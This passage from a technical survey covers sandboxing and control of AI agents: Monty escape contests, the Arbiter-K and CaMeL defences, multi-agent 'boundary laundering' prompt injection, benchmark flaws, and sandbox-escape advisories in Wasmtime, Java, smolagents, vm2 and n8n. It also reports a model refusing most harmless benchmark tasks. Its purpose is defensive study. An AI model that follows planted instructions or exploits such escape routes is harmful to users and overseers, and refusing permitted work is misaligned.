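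The benchmark did not compare Monty with other environments, so the gains probably come from having the agent write programs rather than from Monty itself. A restricted Python with a short list of host functions was enough for the applications in the benchmark. Programs in Monty can't install outside packages, and Pydantic recommends a container or a full virtual machine for agents that run build tools or need a real file system.

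Speed is not an obstacle to running an agent's code this way. Pydantic measured the time needed to create a sandbox and run ten commands. Monty took 1.2 milliseconds, an interpreter in Wasmtime about 200 and a local Docker container about 900. The comparison favours Monty because it used a pool of processes that were already running and kept its session between commands, while the others started afresh and repeated earlier commands. But even 900 milliseconds is short compared with the time a language model takes to produce many of its replies.

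### Attempts to break out

A demonstration that a program can do useful work inside the machine is no evidence that a hostile program can't escape, because the demonstration program wasn't written to escape. Testing this requires someone to attack the machine, and a failed attack shows only that this attacker didn't find a way out.

Willison put OpenAI's GPT-5.5 inside the MicroPython plugin and challenged it to escape. It had not escaped by 6 June 2026. This was one informal trial of one model, with no stated number of attempts, and OpenAI has since released stronger models. Willison doesn't recommend the package to anyone unwilling to take a significant risk.

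Monty's history shows that failed attempts to break out may be weak evidence of security. In an early post about Monty, Pydantic had the impression that several people had tried hard to break out and that none had succeeded. In April 2026, the company put Monty on a public server with a secret and offered $5,000 to anyone who could read the secret. According to Pydantic, the server received about 1.5 million requests, people made 65 submissions, and somebody won in less than 48 hours. The winner ran code on the server by exploiting a use-after-free, an error in which a program keeps using memory it has already released. Rust normally prevents such errors, but this one involved code marked "unsafe", where the compiler doesn't enforce all of its memory rules.

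Pydantic fixed the flaw, rechecked the other unsafe code and doubled the prize. *Hack Monty Round 3 & Round 2 results* reports that nobody escaped in the second round, which began in late May. This is better evidence than Willison's trial because many people could attack the server and had a reason to. But it applies to the versions on the server at the time, and Monty has changed a great deal since. A third round, with a prize of up to $20,000, ran through August.

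The most important change was to assume that someone will escape again. Monty used to run inside the application's own process, so an escape gave the attacker access to everything the application had. On ordinary computers, the Python and JavaScript packages now run it in separate worker processes, and Pydantic (2026) explains that no amount of work could make the interpreter fully crash-proof against hostile input. Workers start with an empty environment, so keys stored in the application's environment variables are not in their memory.

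But a worker is still an ordinary process, and Monty adds no container around it, so an attacker who took control of one would normally gain its ambient authority. By default, a worker serves up to 1,000 sessions before Pydantic's software replaces it, and a compromised worker could see the later sessions. Pydantic advises using each worker for only one session if the people sharing the workers don't trust one another. A developer can also run the workers on a different machine, so that an escape doesn't reach the agent's machine.

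Monty can also run inside a second virtual machine, such as WebAssembly. Willison tried this soon after Monty came out, in *Running Pydantic's Monty Rust sandboxed Python subset in WebAssembly*. An attacker who exploited a memory error in Monty would still be inside WebAssembly, and would need a second flaw, in the WebAssembly engine or a host function, to reach the host.

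## Tests in which tool calls become checked instructions

Running Monty inside WebAssembly makes it harder for an attacker to take over the host, but an agent can still misuse the host functions the developer gave it. The other design addresses this by treating each tool call as an instruction that software checks before carrying it out. Researchers have tested two systems of this kind, Arbiter-K and CaMeL, largely on the same benchmark, AgentDojo.

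AgentDojo simulates office software, a bank, travel bookings and a Slack workspace. It combines 97 harmless user tasks with 35 attacker goals to make 949 attacked tasks. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains that the attacker's text is planted where outside text would normally appear, such as in an email or a file. After each run, fixed programs check the simulated accounts for actions by the agent, such as sending a message or moving money. Researchers usually report how many attacks succeed and how many harmless tasks the agent still completes.

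### Arbiter-K's instruction set

In Arbiter-K, which dates from April 2026, Wen and colleagues sort everything an agent does into twenty instructions in five groups.

| Group | Examples | What the group does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cognitive | GENERATE, DECOMPOSE | Has the model write text or make a plan |
| Memory | LOAD, COMPRESS | Fetches, stores and shortens information |
| Execution | TOOL_CALL, DELEGATE | Acts on the outside world or hands work to another agent |
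| Normative | VERIFY, INTERRUPT | Checks an action or asks a person |
| Meta-cognitive | EVALUATE_PROGRESS, MONITOR_RESOURCES | Judges progress and keeps track of costs |

Unlike Wirth's eight instructions, many of Arbiter-K's can give different results from the same data, because a language model carries them out. COMPRESS, for instance, may leave out an important fact or invent one. The model therefore only proposes actions, and the rule-based kernel decides on them.

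The kernel tracks taint by marking data from outside sources, private local data and everything the model generates. It does not allow marked data to reach a high-risk instruction. Only VERIFY, which stands for a person's approval or a strict fixed check, can remove a mark.

Suppose a user asks an agent to pay a supplier, and someone has planted a different account number in the supplier's email.

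| Step | What happens | What the kernel does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LOAD | The agent fetches the email | Marks the email |
| GENERATE | The model proposes a payment to the planted account | Marks the proposal |
| TOOL_CALL | The agent tries to make the payment | Finds marked data at a high-risk instruction and blocks the call |
| VERIFY | A fixed rule compares the account with the company's records | Keeps the mark, because the accounts differ |

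The kernel marks everything the model writes, so it can block the planted number without detecting an attack, but it would also block a legitimate payment at the same step. Taken literally, the rule requires a separate check before any high-risk action, so the protection depends on the quality of that check. A person who approves every request without reading it would let the planted payment through.

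### Replaying attacks that had worked

To test the kernel, Wen and colleagues collected 1,914 harmful steps from attacks that had succeeded, 539 from the AgentDojo benchmark and the rest from Agent-SafetyBench. They replayed each case up to the harmful step and recorded whether the kernel blocked it. They did the same with 312 harmless steps, 255 from AgentDojo and 57 they wrote themselves. The main host was OpenClaw, an open-source agent with some safety rules of its own.

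| | OpenClaw's rules only | With Arbiter-K added |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful steps blocked | 118 of 1,914 (6.17%) | 1,779 of 1,914 (92.95%) |
| Harmless steps allowed | 290 of 312 (92.95%) | 277 of 312 (88.78%) |

(It is a coincidence that 92.95% appears twice.)

The 135 harmful steps that still got through were mostly file reads and web fetches. A missed web fetch can be serious because fetching a page also sends data out. The additional harmless steps that Arbiter-K blocked mostly involved delegating work, changing calendars and sending messages to outsiders, which are common reasons for having an agent. The combined rules blocked 16 of the 57 harmless steps that the team wrote, while OpenClaw's rules alone blocked 12.

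On NanoBot, a smaller agent, blocking rose from 1.41% to 94.20%. It is less clear how many harmless steps were also blocked there. Wen and colleagues write that Arbiter-K, without the host's own rules, allowed 192 of 194 harmless steps, but the blocking rates they list for the same set-up imply about 183.

They also tested each set of rules separately on OpenClaw. Rules that judge one instruction at a time blocked 93.0% of the harmful steps, as many as the full system. Taint tracking, which follows data from one instruction to the next, therefore added almost nothing in this test, probably because most of the harmful steps looked dangerous by themselves. Attacks built from ordinary-looking steps would test it better.

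A replayed attack also can't change after it is blocked. A real agent that has read a planted instruction may try another way to carry it out, and an attacker who knows the rules can plan for them. The traces came from GPT-4o and three Claude models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4, all well behind current models. Their age matters more for the harmless steps than for the blocking rate, because newer agents take on longer and more varied work, while every case in the blocking rate starts with a model that has already been fooled.

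Wen and colleagues also looked at 539 whole runs. Arbiter-K blocked at least one step in 98.33% of them, compared with 23.01% for OpenClaw's rules. Arbiter-K's first block typically came halfway through the run, after the agent's earlier actions had already taken effect. It blocked 1,196 of 3,198 steps, though the figures don't show how many of those were harmful. After a block, the kernel can send the model a short explanation instead of ending the session. The team measured how much earlier work this could save, but not whether agents went on to finish their tasks.

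The prototype has 28,914 lines of Python, not counting Python itself. That is a lot for a program that should meet Anderson's condition of being small enough to verify.

### An instruction that runs shell commands

Some of those lines analyse shell commands, which an agent can run with TOOL_CALL. A shell is a full programming language, so the kernel has to work out from the text what a command will do.

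Wen and colleagues checked their analyser on the 36 shell commands in their attack traces, which used only 13 different programs. It gave all 36 a type and a risk label, but this does not show that the types and labels were right, and 36 is a small sample.

Better analysis can't fully solve the problem, because a command can start another program whose behaviour doesn't appear in the command's text. *AgentKernel* makes the point more generally that software that inspects a tool's parameters has no control over other processes the tool starts. The shell provides a way around Arbiter-K's interpreter, as native code did in the p-System.

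The remedy is to run the command in a sandbox as well. Wen and colleagues already require a strict sandbox for TOOL_BUILD, the instruction an agent uses to write new tools.

### CaMeL: the plan comes before the data

In Arbiter-K, the model reads outside text and then proposes its next action. CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), which Google DeepMind published in 2025, has the model decide on its actions before it reads anything from outside. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, and Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

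1. A planning model receives the user's request and descriptions of the tools. It writes a program for the whole task in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls. It stores the results in variables, whose contents the planning model never sees.
3. If the program needs to make sense of some text, it calls a second model, the quarantined model, which has no tools. The answer goes into another variable.
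4. The interpreter records where each value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, a short Python function called a policy looks at these records and allows or refuses the call.

In an example from Nikolaou and colleagues, a program reads the messages in a channel, uses the quarantined model to find Bob's email address in them, and sends "Meeting at 3pm" to that address. An attacker who plants an instruction in the channel can't add a step, because the program is already written, but might still get the quarantined model to return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. A policy that accepts only trusted recipients would block that message, but it would also block one to Bob's real address.

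CaMeL is quite close to a p-code machine. A model writes the guest program, the interpreter carries out every step, and the program can affect the world only through tool calls.

### How much the policies cost

In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks, with and without its policies. They ran each of the 16 harmless tasks three times. Some of the attacked runs did not finish, so the table counts only those that did.

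| | GPT-5.2 | MiMo-v2.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmless tasks completed, no policies | 32 of 48 (66.7%) | 34 of 48 (70.8%) |
| Harmless tasks completed, with policies | 18 of 48 (37.5%) | 18 of 48 (37.5%) |
| Successful attacks, no policies | 1 of 240 | 4 of 382 |
| Successful attacks, with policies | 0 of 231 | 0 of 357 |

With only 16 different tasks, the completion rates are uncertain by more than 20 percentage points either way. Still, the policies stopped the agent from completing almost half of the tasks it could otherwise do, and only five attacks succeeded without them.

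The policies are still useful. Garby and colleagues found that 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack needed a tool or file that a sensible plan for the task would never use, and fixing the plan in advance defeats nearly all of these. An attacker who knew about CaMeL would instead concentrate on the values inside the plan, where the policies are the main protection.

In two of the five successes, the user had asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planning model couldn't see the file, so it wrote a program with a branch for every tool, which would carry out whatever the file said. This program was a small general-purpose interpreter running inside CaMeL's interpreter, and it executed the attacker's file. A fixed plan restricts an agent only if the plan is narrow, and this one let the file choose any tool.

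Nikolaou and colleagues' results also suggest that CaMeL often fails to complete harmless tasks. They ran all 97 harmless AgentDojo tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5 and no attacks, so every refusal was unnecessary. CaMeL refused 17 tasks that their checker also refused, and most of another 9 that their checker allowed. In 22 other cases, the plan didn't do what the user wanted.

### Can anyone check the plans?

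CaMeL's programs are written in a form of Python. In *Operationalizing CaMeL*, Tallam and Miller (2025) argue that this makes them hard to analyse, because Python doesn't fix variable types in advance and an error can make a program jump to a different place. They propose a stricter language with limited loops, simple function calls and security labels built into the types, so that a tool could prove facts about a program before it runs. They also warn that a company with hundreds of tools would end up with hundreds of separately written policies, which would be difficult to keep consistent. Both work at a security company, and they offer little data of their own.

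*CaMeLoT* partly answers the first criticism by showing that a tool can analyse CaMeL's Python subset quite well. The subset leaves out some of the most troublesome features, such as unrestricted loops. Nikolaou and colleagues turn each plan into a set of states, one for each point in the program. They represent a loop as a choice between going round again and leaving, so the number of states stays finite however often the loop runs. A model checker then explores every path through these states to test the plan against the rules. It could fully check 22 of CaMeL's 28 policies. The other six depend on facts that only become known while the plan runs, such as who has access to a file.

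Seeing the whole plan in advance also makes new kinds of rule possible. One of their examples is for an agent that handles security alerts:

AG(create_ticket ⇒ AF(resolve ∨ escalate))

AG means "at every point on every path", AF means "sooner or later on every path", and ∨ means "or". The rule requires the agent to eventually resolve every ticket it opens or escalate it to specialists. As Schneider showed, a monitor that can only stop a program can't enforce this kind of rule. A checker that sees the whole plan can reject it if some path never resolves or escalates the ticket.

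The checker caught all seven deliberately unsafe plans, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. This was expected, because Nikolaou and colleagues chose the rules to go beyond what CaMeL can express. The checker also verifies only whether a plan calls the tool for resolving a ticket, not whether anybody has dealt with the underlying problem.

Garby and colleagues designed a new language, LLMbda, after finding several gaps in CaMeL's tracking. When a branch depends on a secret, CaMeL marks the variables the branch changes if it runs, but not if the program skips it, even though an unchanged variable can reveal just as much. CaMeL also restarts failed plans from outside the part that tracks data, so repeated failures can leak a secret bit by bit.

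In LLMbda, every value carries a label and every rule of the language passes the labels on. Garby and colleagues gave a machine-checked proof that secret inputs can't affect the public outputs of any LLMbda program, except by affecting whether the program finishes. Since a language model's answers are partly random, the theorem is about the probabilities of different outputs. It also covers code that a model writes during the run, and the interpreter in the proof is the same program that calls the model.

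Garby and colleagues' test agent, Randori, completed 75% of the harmless banking tasks with GPT-5.2 and resisted all but 2 of 1,296 attacks across three models. It first practises its plan in a simulated world, where it can make mistakes without doing harm or picking up untrusted data. The planning model may also "endorse" untrusted data in advance, which lets the program use it in a sensitive call. Without this option, completion fell from 75% to 62.5% with one model and from 64.6% to 54.2% with another.

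Randori therefore completes about twice as many tasks as CaMeL with policies, but the comparison isn't quite fair, because Randori enforces only some of CaMeL's policies. The theorem also assumes that the developer has labelled every data source correctly and put checks in every sensitive tool.

### When one agent gives another its instructions

Many systems now have one agent that divides up the work and others that specialise. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that such a system isn't safe even if each agent runs its own copy of CaMeL.

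Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrate what they call boundary laundering. A user asks a coordinating agent to send Julie a summary of some job applications on Slack. One agent reads the applications from a database in which an attacker has planted an instruction. Neither that agent nor the coordinator changes its plan, because their planning models never see the data. But the coordinator then puts the summary into its request to a third agent, which sends messages. The third agent treats the whole request as coming from its user, so its planning model reads the planted instruction and adds a step that emails the applications to the attacker.

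They also proved that the problem is general for agents arranged in a tree, where each parent calls its children as tools. They say that a system has control-flow integrity if trusted information alone determines its plan for which tools to call. The theorem assumes that a user can ask any agent to fetch something with one tool and return the result, or to use the result in a call to another tool. If there are at least two agents and some tool returns untrusted data, the system as a whole lacks control-flow integrity, even if each agent has it. Let A be an agent with such a tool:

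- If A has a child, some request makes A fetch the data and put it into its instruction to the child. The child's plan then depends on untrusted data.
- If A has a parent, some request makes the parent get the data from A and put it into a second instruction to A. A's own plan then depends on untrusted data.

In a tree with two or more agents, every agent has a parent or a child, so at least one of these cases applies. The proof shows that a dangerous request always exists, but it doesn't show how often one would occur.

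Multi-CaMeL splits each request between agents into two parts. One is a message containing the instruction. The interpreter ensures that this message doesn't depend on any tool's output. The other is a set of variables holding everything that comes from tools. The receiving agent's program can use these variables, but its planning model can't see them. Each agent's plan therefore depends only on trusted text, and so does the large plan we get by replacing each call to another agent with that agent's plan. Untrusted data can still influence which of the planned branches the program takes.

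Peters-Gill and colleagues divided AgentDojo's tools among several agents and ran 949 attacks for each model and set-up. The table gives the percentage that succeeded.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL on each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
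| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

The average of 12.9% comes almost entirely from two older models. The drop from 0.2% to 0.0% is about nine attacks out of 4,745. All of them were boundary laundering, which is better evidence for the new protocol than the percentages are.

The team measured usefulness mainly on AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks. Giving each agent CaMeL lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the losses were 13.4 and 0.85 points. Most failures happened because an agent had to commit to a plan before seeing the data. If a search came back empty, for instance, the agent could only follow steps already in the plan.

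All of these runs used CaMeL without policies. The results therefore show how well fixed plans keep attackers from adding actions, but not how well policies protect the values inside those actions. The losses in usefulness also leave out the further loss that policies cause, which was large in Garby and colleagues' banking tests.

### How far to trust AgentDojo

GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without CaMeL, so for that model the benchmark couldn't show any benefit from a defence. In *AutoDojo* (2026), AgentDojo's fixed attack likewise succeeded less than 10% of the time against DeepSeek-v4-Pro with no defence. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution against concluding that such models are safe, because attacks succeeded against every leading model tested in a large public competition.

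Fixed attacks can also make a weak defence look perfect. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, tested a simple filter in which a second model rewrites each tool's output to remove suspicious instructions. No AgentDojo attack got past it. The team then raised the attack success rate on the Slack tasks from 0% to 30% by using deceptive templates and, where those failed, a model that revised its attacks after each attempt. AutoDojo's generated attacks beat another filter, PIGuard, 8.2% of the time, compared with 0% for the fixed attack.

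An attack success rate of zero can also mean that the agent did nothing. In *Render Before Reading* (2026), no attack succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 with its default instructions, but the logs showed that it often put off financial actions when the request was vague. The experimenters had to tell it that it had enough information to act. In Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests, Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks, perhaps because it recognised a security benchmark.

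Some of the benchmark's scoring is faulty. Bhagwatkar and colleagues found attacks that overwrite information the user's task depends on, such as the amounts on a bill, so no agent could complete it. In one case, the scoring program fails an agent that sends the right message if it also sends a second one. Correcting such problems raised GPT-4o's success on attacked tasks from 60.9% to 72.2%. The scoring can also overcount successful attacks. According to Garby and colleagues, one travel attack counts as successful if the agent merely quotes a hotel review that contains the attacker's words.

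The tasks are mostly predictable, which suits a system that plans in advance. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) criticises current benchmarks because their tasks rarely depend on what the agent finds while working. *StepGuard* (2026) describes a newer benchmark, AgentDyn, where agents have to change their plans and some third-party instructions are helpful. CaMeL would probably fail more tasks on AgentDyn, because its planning model never receives those instructions.

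### Comparing the defences

Bhagwatkar and colleagues compared several defences on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. They couldn't fully reproduce CaMeL's results, so they used its published figures.

| Defence | Successful attacks | Harmless tasks completed when not under attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 57.7% | 83.0% |
| A model that detects planted instructions | 8.0% | 41.5% |
| A model that rewrites tool outputs | 0.0% | 74.1% |
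| CaMeL | 0.0% | 53.6% |

The 30% success rate under stronger attacks is a good reason not to choose the rewriting filter over CaMeL, even though the filter looks better in this table. The filter has to recognise an attack, so an attacker can keep changing the wording until something works. CaMeL's planning model never reads the planted text, so the wording can't change which actions are in the plan, though it can still change what the quarantined model returns. None of the tests of Arbiter-K or CaMeL described here used an attacker who adapted to the defence, so their low attack success rates are best-case figures until someone runs such a test.

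Systems that let the agent plan as it goes seem to lose less of their usefulness. *AGENTARMOR* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes one that builds a dependency graph of the agent's run so far and checks it before each tool call. The paper reports a 3% attack success rate on AgentDojo and a loss in usefulness of only about 1%. The guarantee is weaker, however, because the software has to infer which text influenced the model's decision.

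Arbiter-K lowers the share of legitimate steps that get through by only about four percentage points. That figure is for single steps, whereas the others are for whole tasks, and a small error rate per step can stop a large share of long tasks. If a task has ten steps and each has an 88.78% chance of getting through, all ten get through about 30% of the time (0.8878¹⁰), compared with about 48% under OpenClaw's rules alone. These numbers are only illustrative, because real steps aren't independent and many are less likely to be blocked than those in the test.

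Attacks also succeed more often when the user's instructions are vague. In AutoDojo's banking tests on Gemini 2.5 Flash, attacks succeeded 66.7% of the time when the user left the choice of action to the agent, and 13.9% when the user specified everything. CaMeL's planning model works from the user's request, so a vague request can lead to a plan that gives outside data too much influence, as in the case of the file with instructions.

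In both of the attacks that succeeded against Randori, the user asked the agent to pay a bill according to a text file whose contents the attacker had replaced. CaMeL's developers had encountered the same case and excluded it from the attacks they aim to prevent. A system that tracks where data comes from can refuse or allow all payments based on files, but it can't tell a genuine bill from a false one. Showing the user the payee and amount before payment might help, if the user knows what the bill should say.

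## The record of flaws in deployed interpreters

CaMeL and Arbiter-K can enforce their rules only if the software that checks the agent's actions works properly. Security advisories are the main public record of how such software has failed. An advisory, usually published by a program's maintainers, describes a flaw, lists the affected versions and rates the flaw's severity. Ratings usually run from 0 to 10, and 9 or more counts as critical.

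The number of advisories is a poor measure of a program's safety. A program with none may be sound, or nobody may have looked for flaws in it. More searching finds more flaws, and AI has made searching much easier. RustSec, a database of flaws in Rust software, had reached advisory number 223 for the year by 31 July (OSV, *RUSTSEC-2026-0223*, 2026) and number 637 by 4 December (OffSeq, *wasmtime · Cranelift*, 2026). Much of that rise probably came from more searching rather than more careless programming.

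The dates on advisories can also mislead. In RustSec's *Advisories for package 'wasmtime'*, sixteen flaws with IDs from 2022 to 2024 are all dated 2 May 2025, presumably because somebody entered them together. An advisory isn't evidence of an attack, since researchers often find a flaw before any attacker does, and advisories leave out the flaws that attackers have found and kept to themselves. Advisories are most useful for showing what kinds of mistake people make, and in which part of the machine.

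### Twelve advisories in one day

On 9 April 2026, Wasmtime's maintainers published twelve advisories, their largest set ever. According to Bytecode Alliance's *Wasmtime's April 9, 2026 Security Advisories* (2026), researchers at Mozilla, Akamai, F5 and the University of California, San Diego found eleven of the flaws in a three-week search with language models. Several AI agents read the code for possible flaws and then tried to reproduce each one, which filtered out false alarms. A user found the twelfth flaw in ordinary use.

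The release contained three times as many advisories as all of 2025, and raised the number of critical ones in the project's history from two to four. Yet Wasmtime was already carefully built. Its developers write it in Rust, test it continuously with random inputs, and have proofs about part of its main compiler.

| Part of Wasmtime | Flaws found by the search | Most serious consequence |
| --- | --- | --- |
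| Winch, a newer compiler that hosts can choose | 4 | Sandbox escape |
| Cranelift, the default compiler | 2 | Sandbox escape |
| Passing text between components | 3 | Writing outside the permitted memory, or a crash |
| Other parts | 2 | A crash of the host, or a leak of data between guests |

The team concentrated on the compilers and on code where Rust doesn't enforce all of its memory rules, so the table partly reflects where they looked. They found most of the flaws in the first week and nothing new after the second. That suggests they had found what those models could find with that method, but the code may still have other flaws.

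The two critical flaws were in compilers that turn bytecode into machine code, and neither affected a host with default settings. The Cranelift flaw affected only ARM hosts that had switched off Spectre protections. It also needed 64-bit memories, which JuliaLang notes are on by default. The Winch flaw affected only hosts that had chosen Winch instead of Cranelift. Docker Scout's *CVE-2026-34987* reports a working demonstration on ARM, while the same mistake may not be exploitable in practice on x86-64. Hosts that used Cranelift on x86-64, historically the most common choice in production, had neither problem.

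Some of these flaws had escaped notice because of gaps in testing. Wasmtime's random tests checked that valid text passed correctly between components, but no test sent invalid text, as a hostile guest might. The project also had no continuous random testing on ARM processors, because the Google service it relied on didn't support them.

The proofs had a similar gap, because nobody had updated the formal model after Cranelift's rules for choosing machine instructions changed in version 32. When the maintainers updated it, the checker flagged the same critical bug that the language models had found. They now plan to run the checker on every change to those rules.

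### The rest of 2026

More serious flaws followed, some in the compiler and others in the host calls that give guests access to files.

| Date | Rating | Faulty part | What a guest could do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 21 May | High | File host call | Empty files that it had no permission to write |
| 8 July | Medium | File host calls | Overwrite files that it had permission only to read |
| Between August and mid-October | High | File host calls | Get out of the file sandbox |
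| 19 October | Critical (two flaws) | Cranelift | Escape the sandbox |
| 4 December | Critical | Cranelift | Read and change the host's data, going by the rating |

The May flaw appears in Crichton's *Upcoming Security Release for Wasmtime on 2026-05-21* (2026). Even when the host marked a guest's files as not writable, the guest could truncate them through the call that opens a file. The July flaw was similar. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-58494* (2026) explains that the calls for renaming and hard-linking files checked permissions on the directories but not on the files. RustSec's *Filesystem sandbox escape when paths or symlinks contain trailing slashes* rates the third file flaw 8.8.

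These flaws matter for an agent because they weaken a very common precaution. A developer might give an agent read-only access to a folder of contracts so that a planted instruction can't make the agent change them. Until the fixes came out, the read-only setting didn't fully protect the contracts.

The Hacker News' *Two Critical Wasmtime Flaws Could Let Malicious WebAssembly Modules Escape Sandboxes* (2026) reports that Wasmtime's maintainers rated the severity of both October flaws at 9.9. One affected every type of processor and the other only ARM. The maintainers had not reported any attacks. An attacker had to get a vulnerable Wasmtime to compile a module of their choosing, so the risk was highest for companies that run other people's code. A host that compiles whatever its agent writes faces much the same risk, since an instruction planted by an attacker may determine what the agent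 writes.

Other flaws let a guest waste the host's resources. *Upcoming Security Release for Wasmtime on 2026-04-30* (Crichton, 2026) describes a flaw that let a guest crash the host by requesting an enormous table. RustSec's *Guest controlled-size host heap allocation through WASIp3 streams* describes a host call that let a guest control how much of the host's memory it used. In December, OffSeq listed a way to stall the host with work that didn't count against the budget for host calls. A crash or stall is a nuisance for someone running one agent, but it can stop many customers' agents at once if they share a process.

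### Would a plain interpreter be safer?

All five critical flaws of 2026 in these advisories were in compilers. A plain interpreter of the kind Wirth published couldn't have had them because it never generates machine code. When a guest loads a number from memory, the interpreter works out the address, compares it with the size of the guest's memory and reads the number. The same short piece of code does this for every load in every program. A compiler has to generate the protection afresh for each load, in the instructions of each type of processor, and then speed up the result without losing any protection.

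An interpreter can corrupt its own memory even when no compiler is at fault. PHP, the language behind about 70% of websites, normally runs programs by translating them into bytecode and interpreting that. In October 2026, *PHP2Shell* (Tzadik, Tamari and colleagues, 2026) reported several memory errors in PHP's core engine, and every version from the past decade had at least one of them. The danger came from outsiders attacking websites, not from guest programs trying to escape, and PHP is vastly larger than a p-code machine. The flaw that won the first Monty prize was also a memory error.

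An interpreter would not have prevented the three file flaws either, because the code for a host call is the same whether the guest's instructions are interpreted or compiled. That code grows with every new thing the agent needs to do, so it deserves at least as much testing as the instruction loop.

Developers should also check what a product means by "interpreter". Wasmtime's interpreter, Pulley, runs its own bytecode, which the Cranelift compiler produces from WebAssembly. A mistake in the parts of Cranelift shared with native compilation could therefore still produce an unsafe program. To avoid the compiler altogether, a host needs an engine that interprets the validated WebAssembly directly.

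The measurements of vWasm imply that interpreted code ran very roughly ten times slower than code from ordinary compilers, and sometimes slower still. For many agents this hardly matters. If a program that fetches three records and adds up a column takes 5 milliseconds when compiled, it might take 50 when interpreted, and the language model may take several seconds to write the next program. The difference would matter for an agent that compresses video or trains a statistical model. Such an agent could use a compiled engine for those jobs alone, in a process that holds nothing valuable.

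### Java's longer record

Java's sandbox faced real attackers for much longer. Browsers used to run small Java programs, called applets, from web pages, so anyone with a website could try to break out of it. Holzinger, Triller and colleagues (2016), in *An In-Depth Study of More Than Ten Years of Java Exploitation*, collected 87 publicly available exploits and sorted them by cause. They found that the exploits relied heavily on nine weaknesses, several of which concerned Java's own libraries.

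Java's way of checking permissions explains why the libraries mattered so much. Suppose an applet asks a library to open a private file. The library has permission to open files and the applet doesn't, so Java has to work out on whose behalf the request comes. It does this roughly as follows:

1. The library method asks the security manager whether to allow the operation.
2. The security manager looks back through the chain of calls that led to this point.
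3. It refuses if any code in the chain lacks the permission.

The rule needs exceptions. A library that draws text has to read font files even when an applet without file access calls it, so trusted code can approve a request and end the search of the call chain there. Some methods also checked only their immediate caller instead of the whole chain. If an attacker could get trusted code to call one of these methods, Java allowed the operation. Holzinger and colleagues list such confused deputies among the main weaknesses, along with applets gaining access to internal classes that Java's designers had meant to keep from them.

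Java applets had the same problem as Hardy's compiler, on a much larger scale. Java's bytecode had a verifier and strict rules about memory, but an applet could call into a huge library that held far more authority than the applet did. Each library method that used this authority had to check correctly whom it was acting for. The security manager was also an object in the same process as the applet, so an attacker who gained enough authority could turn it off.

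Java's maintainers eventually gave up on the security manager. OpenJDK's *Deprecate the Security Manager for Removal* (2021) gives several reasons. Browsers had stopped running applets, and few people used the security manager on servers. Its permissions were hard to set correctly, its checks were slow, and maintaining it took a lot of work because more than a thousand library methods had to check permissions. Java 24, released in March 2025, permanently disabled the security manager. The maintainers advise people who need a sandbox to use one outside Java, such as a container or a virtual machine.

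Their decision is a discouraging precedent for anyone who wants to give an agent a large existing library and then add a permission check to each dangerous method. It doesn't prove that a language can't confine programs within one process, because the main reasons for it were the effort involved and low demand.

### Filtered Python and JavaScript

Many agent and automation products take a similar approach with Python or JavaScript, because language models write both well. These products start with the ordinary language and try to block its dangerous parts.

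Hugging Face's smolagents, a library for building agents that write Python, includes its own interpreter, which runs the agent's program piece by piece. It refuses to import modules outside an approved list and blocks some functions and attributes. Two advisories in 2025 described escapes. In one, a program could use permitted modules to reach forbidden ones and run any code on the host. In the other, the filter missed some of Python's special attributes. According to the second advisory, an attacker would need prompt injection to make the agent write the harmful program, which is the situation the filter was meant to guard against. Hugging Face warns in its documentation that no local Python sandbox can be completely secure, and recommends a separate environment for better isolation.

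vm2, a popular JavaScript library for running untrusted code, put a protective wrapper around every object that passed between guest and host. After a series of critical escapes, its maintainer discontinued it in July 2023 and told users to move to a library that runs the guest in a separate instance of the JavaScript engine. Work on vm2 later resumed, and in January 2026 the project published another critical escape.

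n8n is a product for automating office work, often with AI agents among the steps. Users can put short JavaScript expressions into a workflow, and n8n filters these before running them. It published critical escapes from this filter in December 2025 and January 2026. In each case, somebody with permission to edit workflows could run their own code on the server.

Another n8n flaw from December 2025 let Python code run commands on the host from inside Pyodide, the standard Python interpreter compiled to WebAssembly. Pyodide lets Python code call the surrounding JavaScript. This is useful and fairly safe in a web page, where the browser confines the JavaScript. On a server, JavaScript often has the full authority of the process, so access to it amounts to a host call that can do almost anything. Version 2.0 of n8n moved Python to a separate process by default.

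### Why filters keep failing

These products share a cause of failure. In Python and JavaScript, nearly every value is an object with links to other objects, such as its type or the function that made it. A program may be able to follow these links from a harmless value to the part of the language that opens files or starts other programs. An attacker can get past the filter if its author missed even one such route, and new versions of the language can add routes that an existing filter doesn't block.

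A WebAssembly guest has much less to work with because its ordinary values are numbers, which have no links to follow. The sandbox's developer therefore has to think about the imported functions and not the whole language. If the developer leaves a needed function off the list of allowed functions, the agent's program fails and somebody complains, whereas a failure to block a dangerous function can go unnoticed until an attacker finds it. This is a reason to follow Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults, which is to deny access unless it is explicitly permitted.

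Wasmtime had the same problem in the one place where it had to filter a large set of names. Windows treats certain file names as references to devices such as printers and modems. JuliaLang's *Wasmtime doesn't fully sandbox all the Windows device filenames* explains that Wasmtime blocked the usual names but missed some unusual spellings, so a guest with access to any directory could reach devices connected to the computer.

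### What reduces the risk

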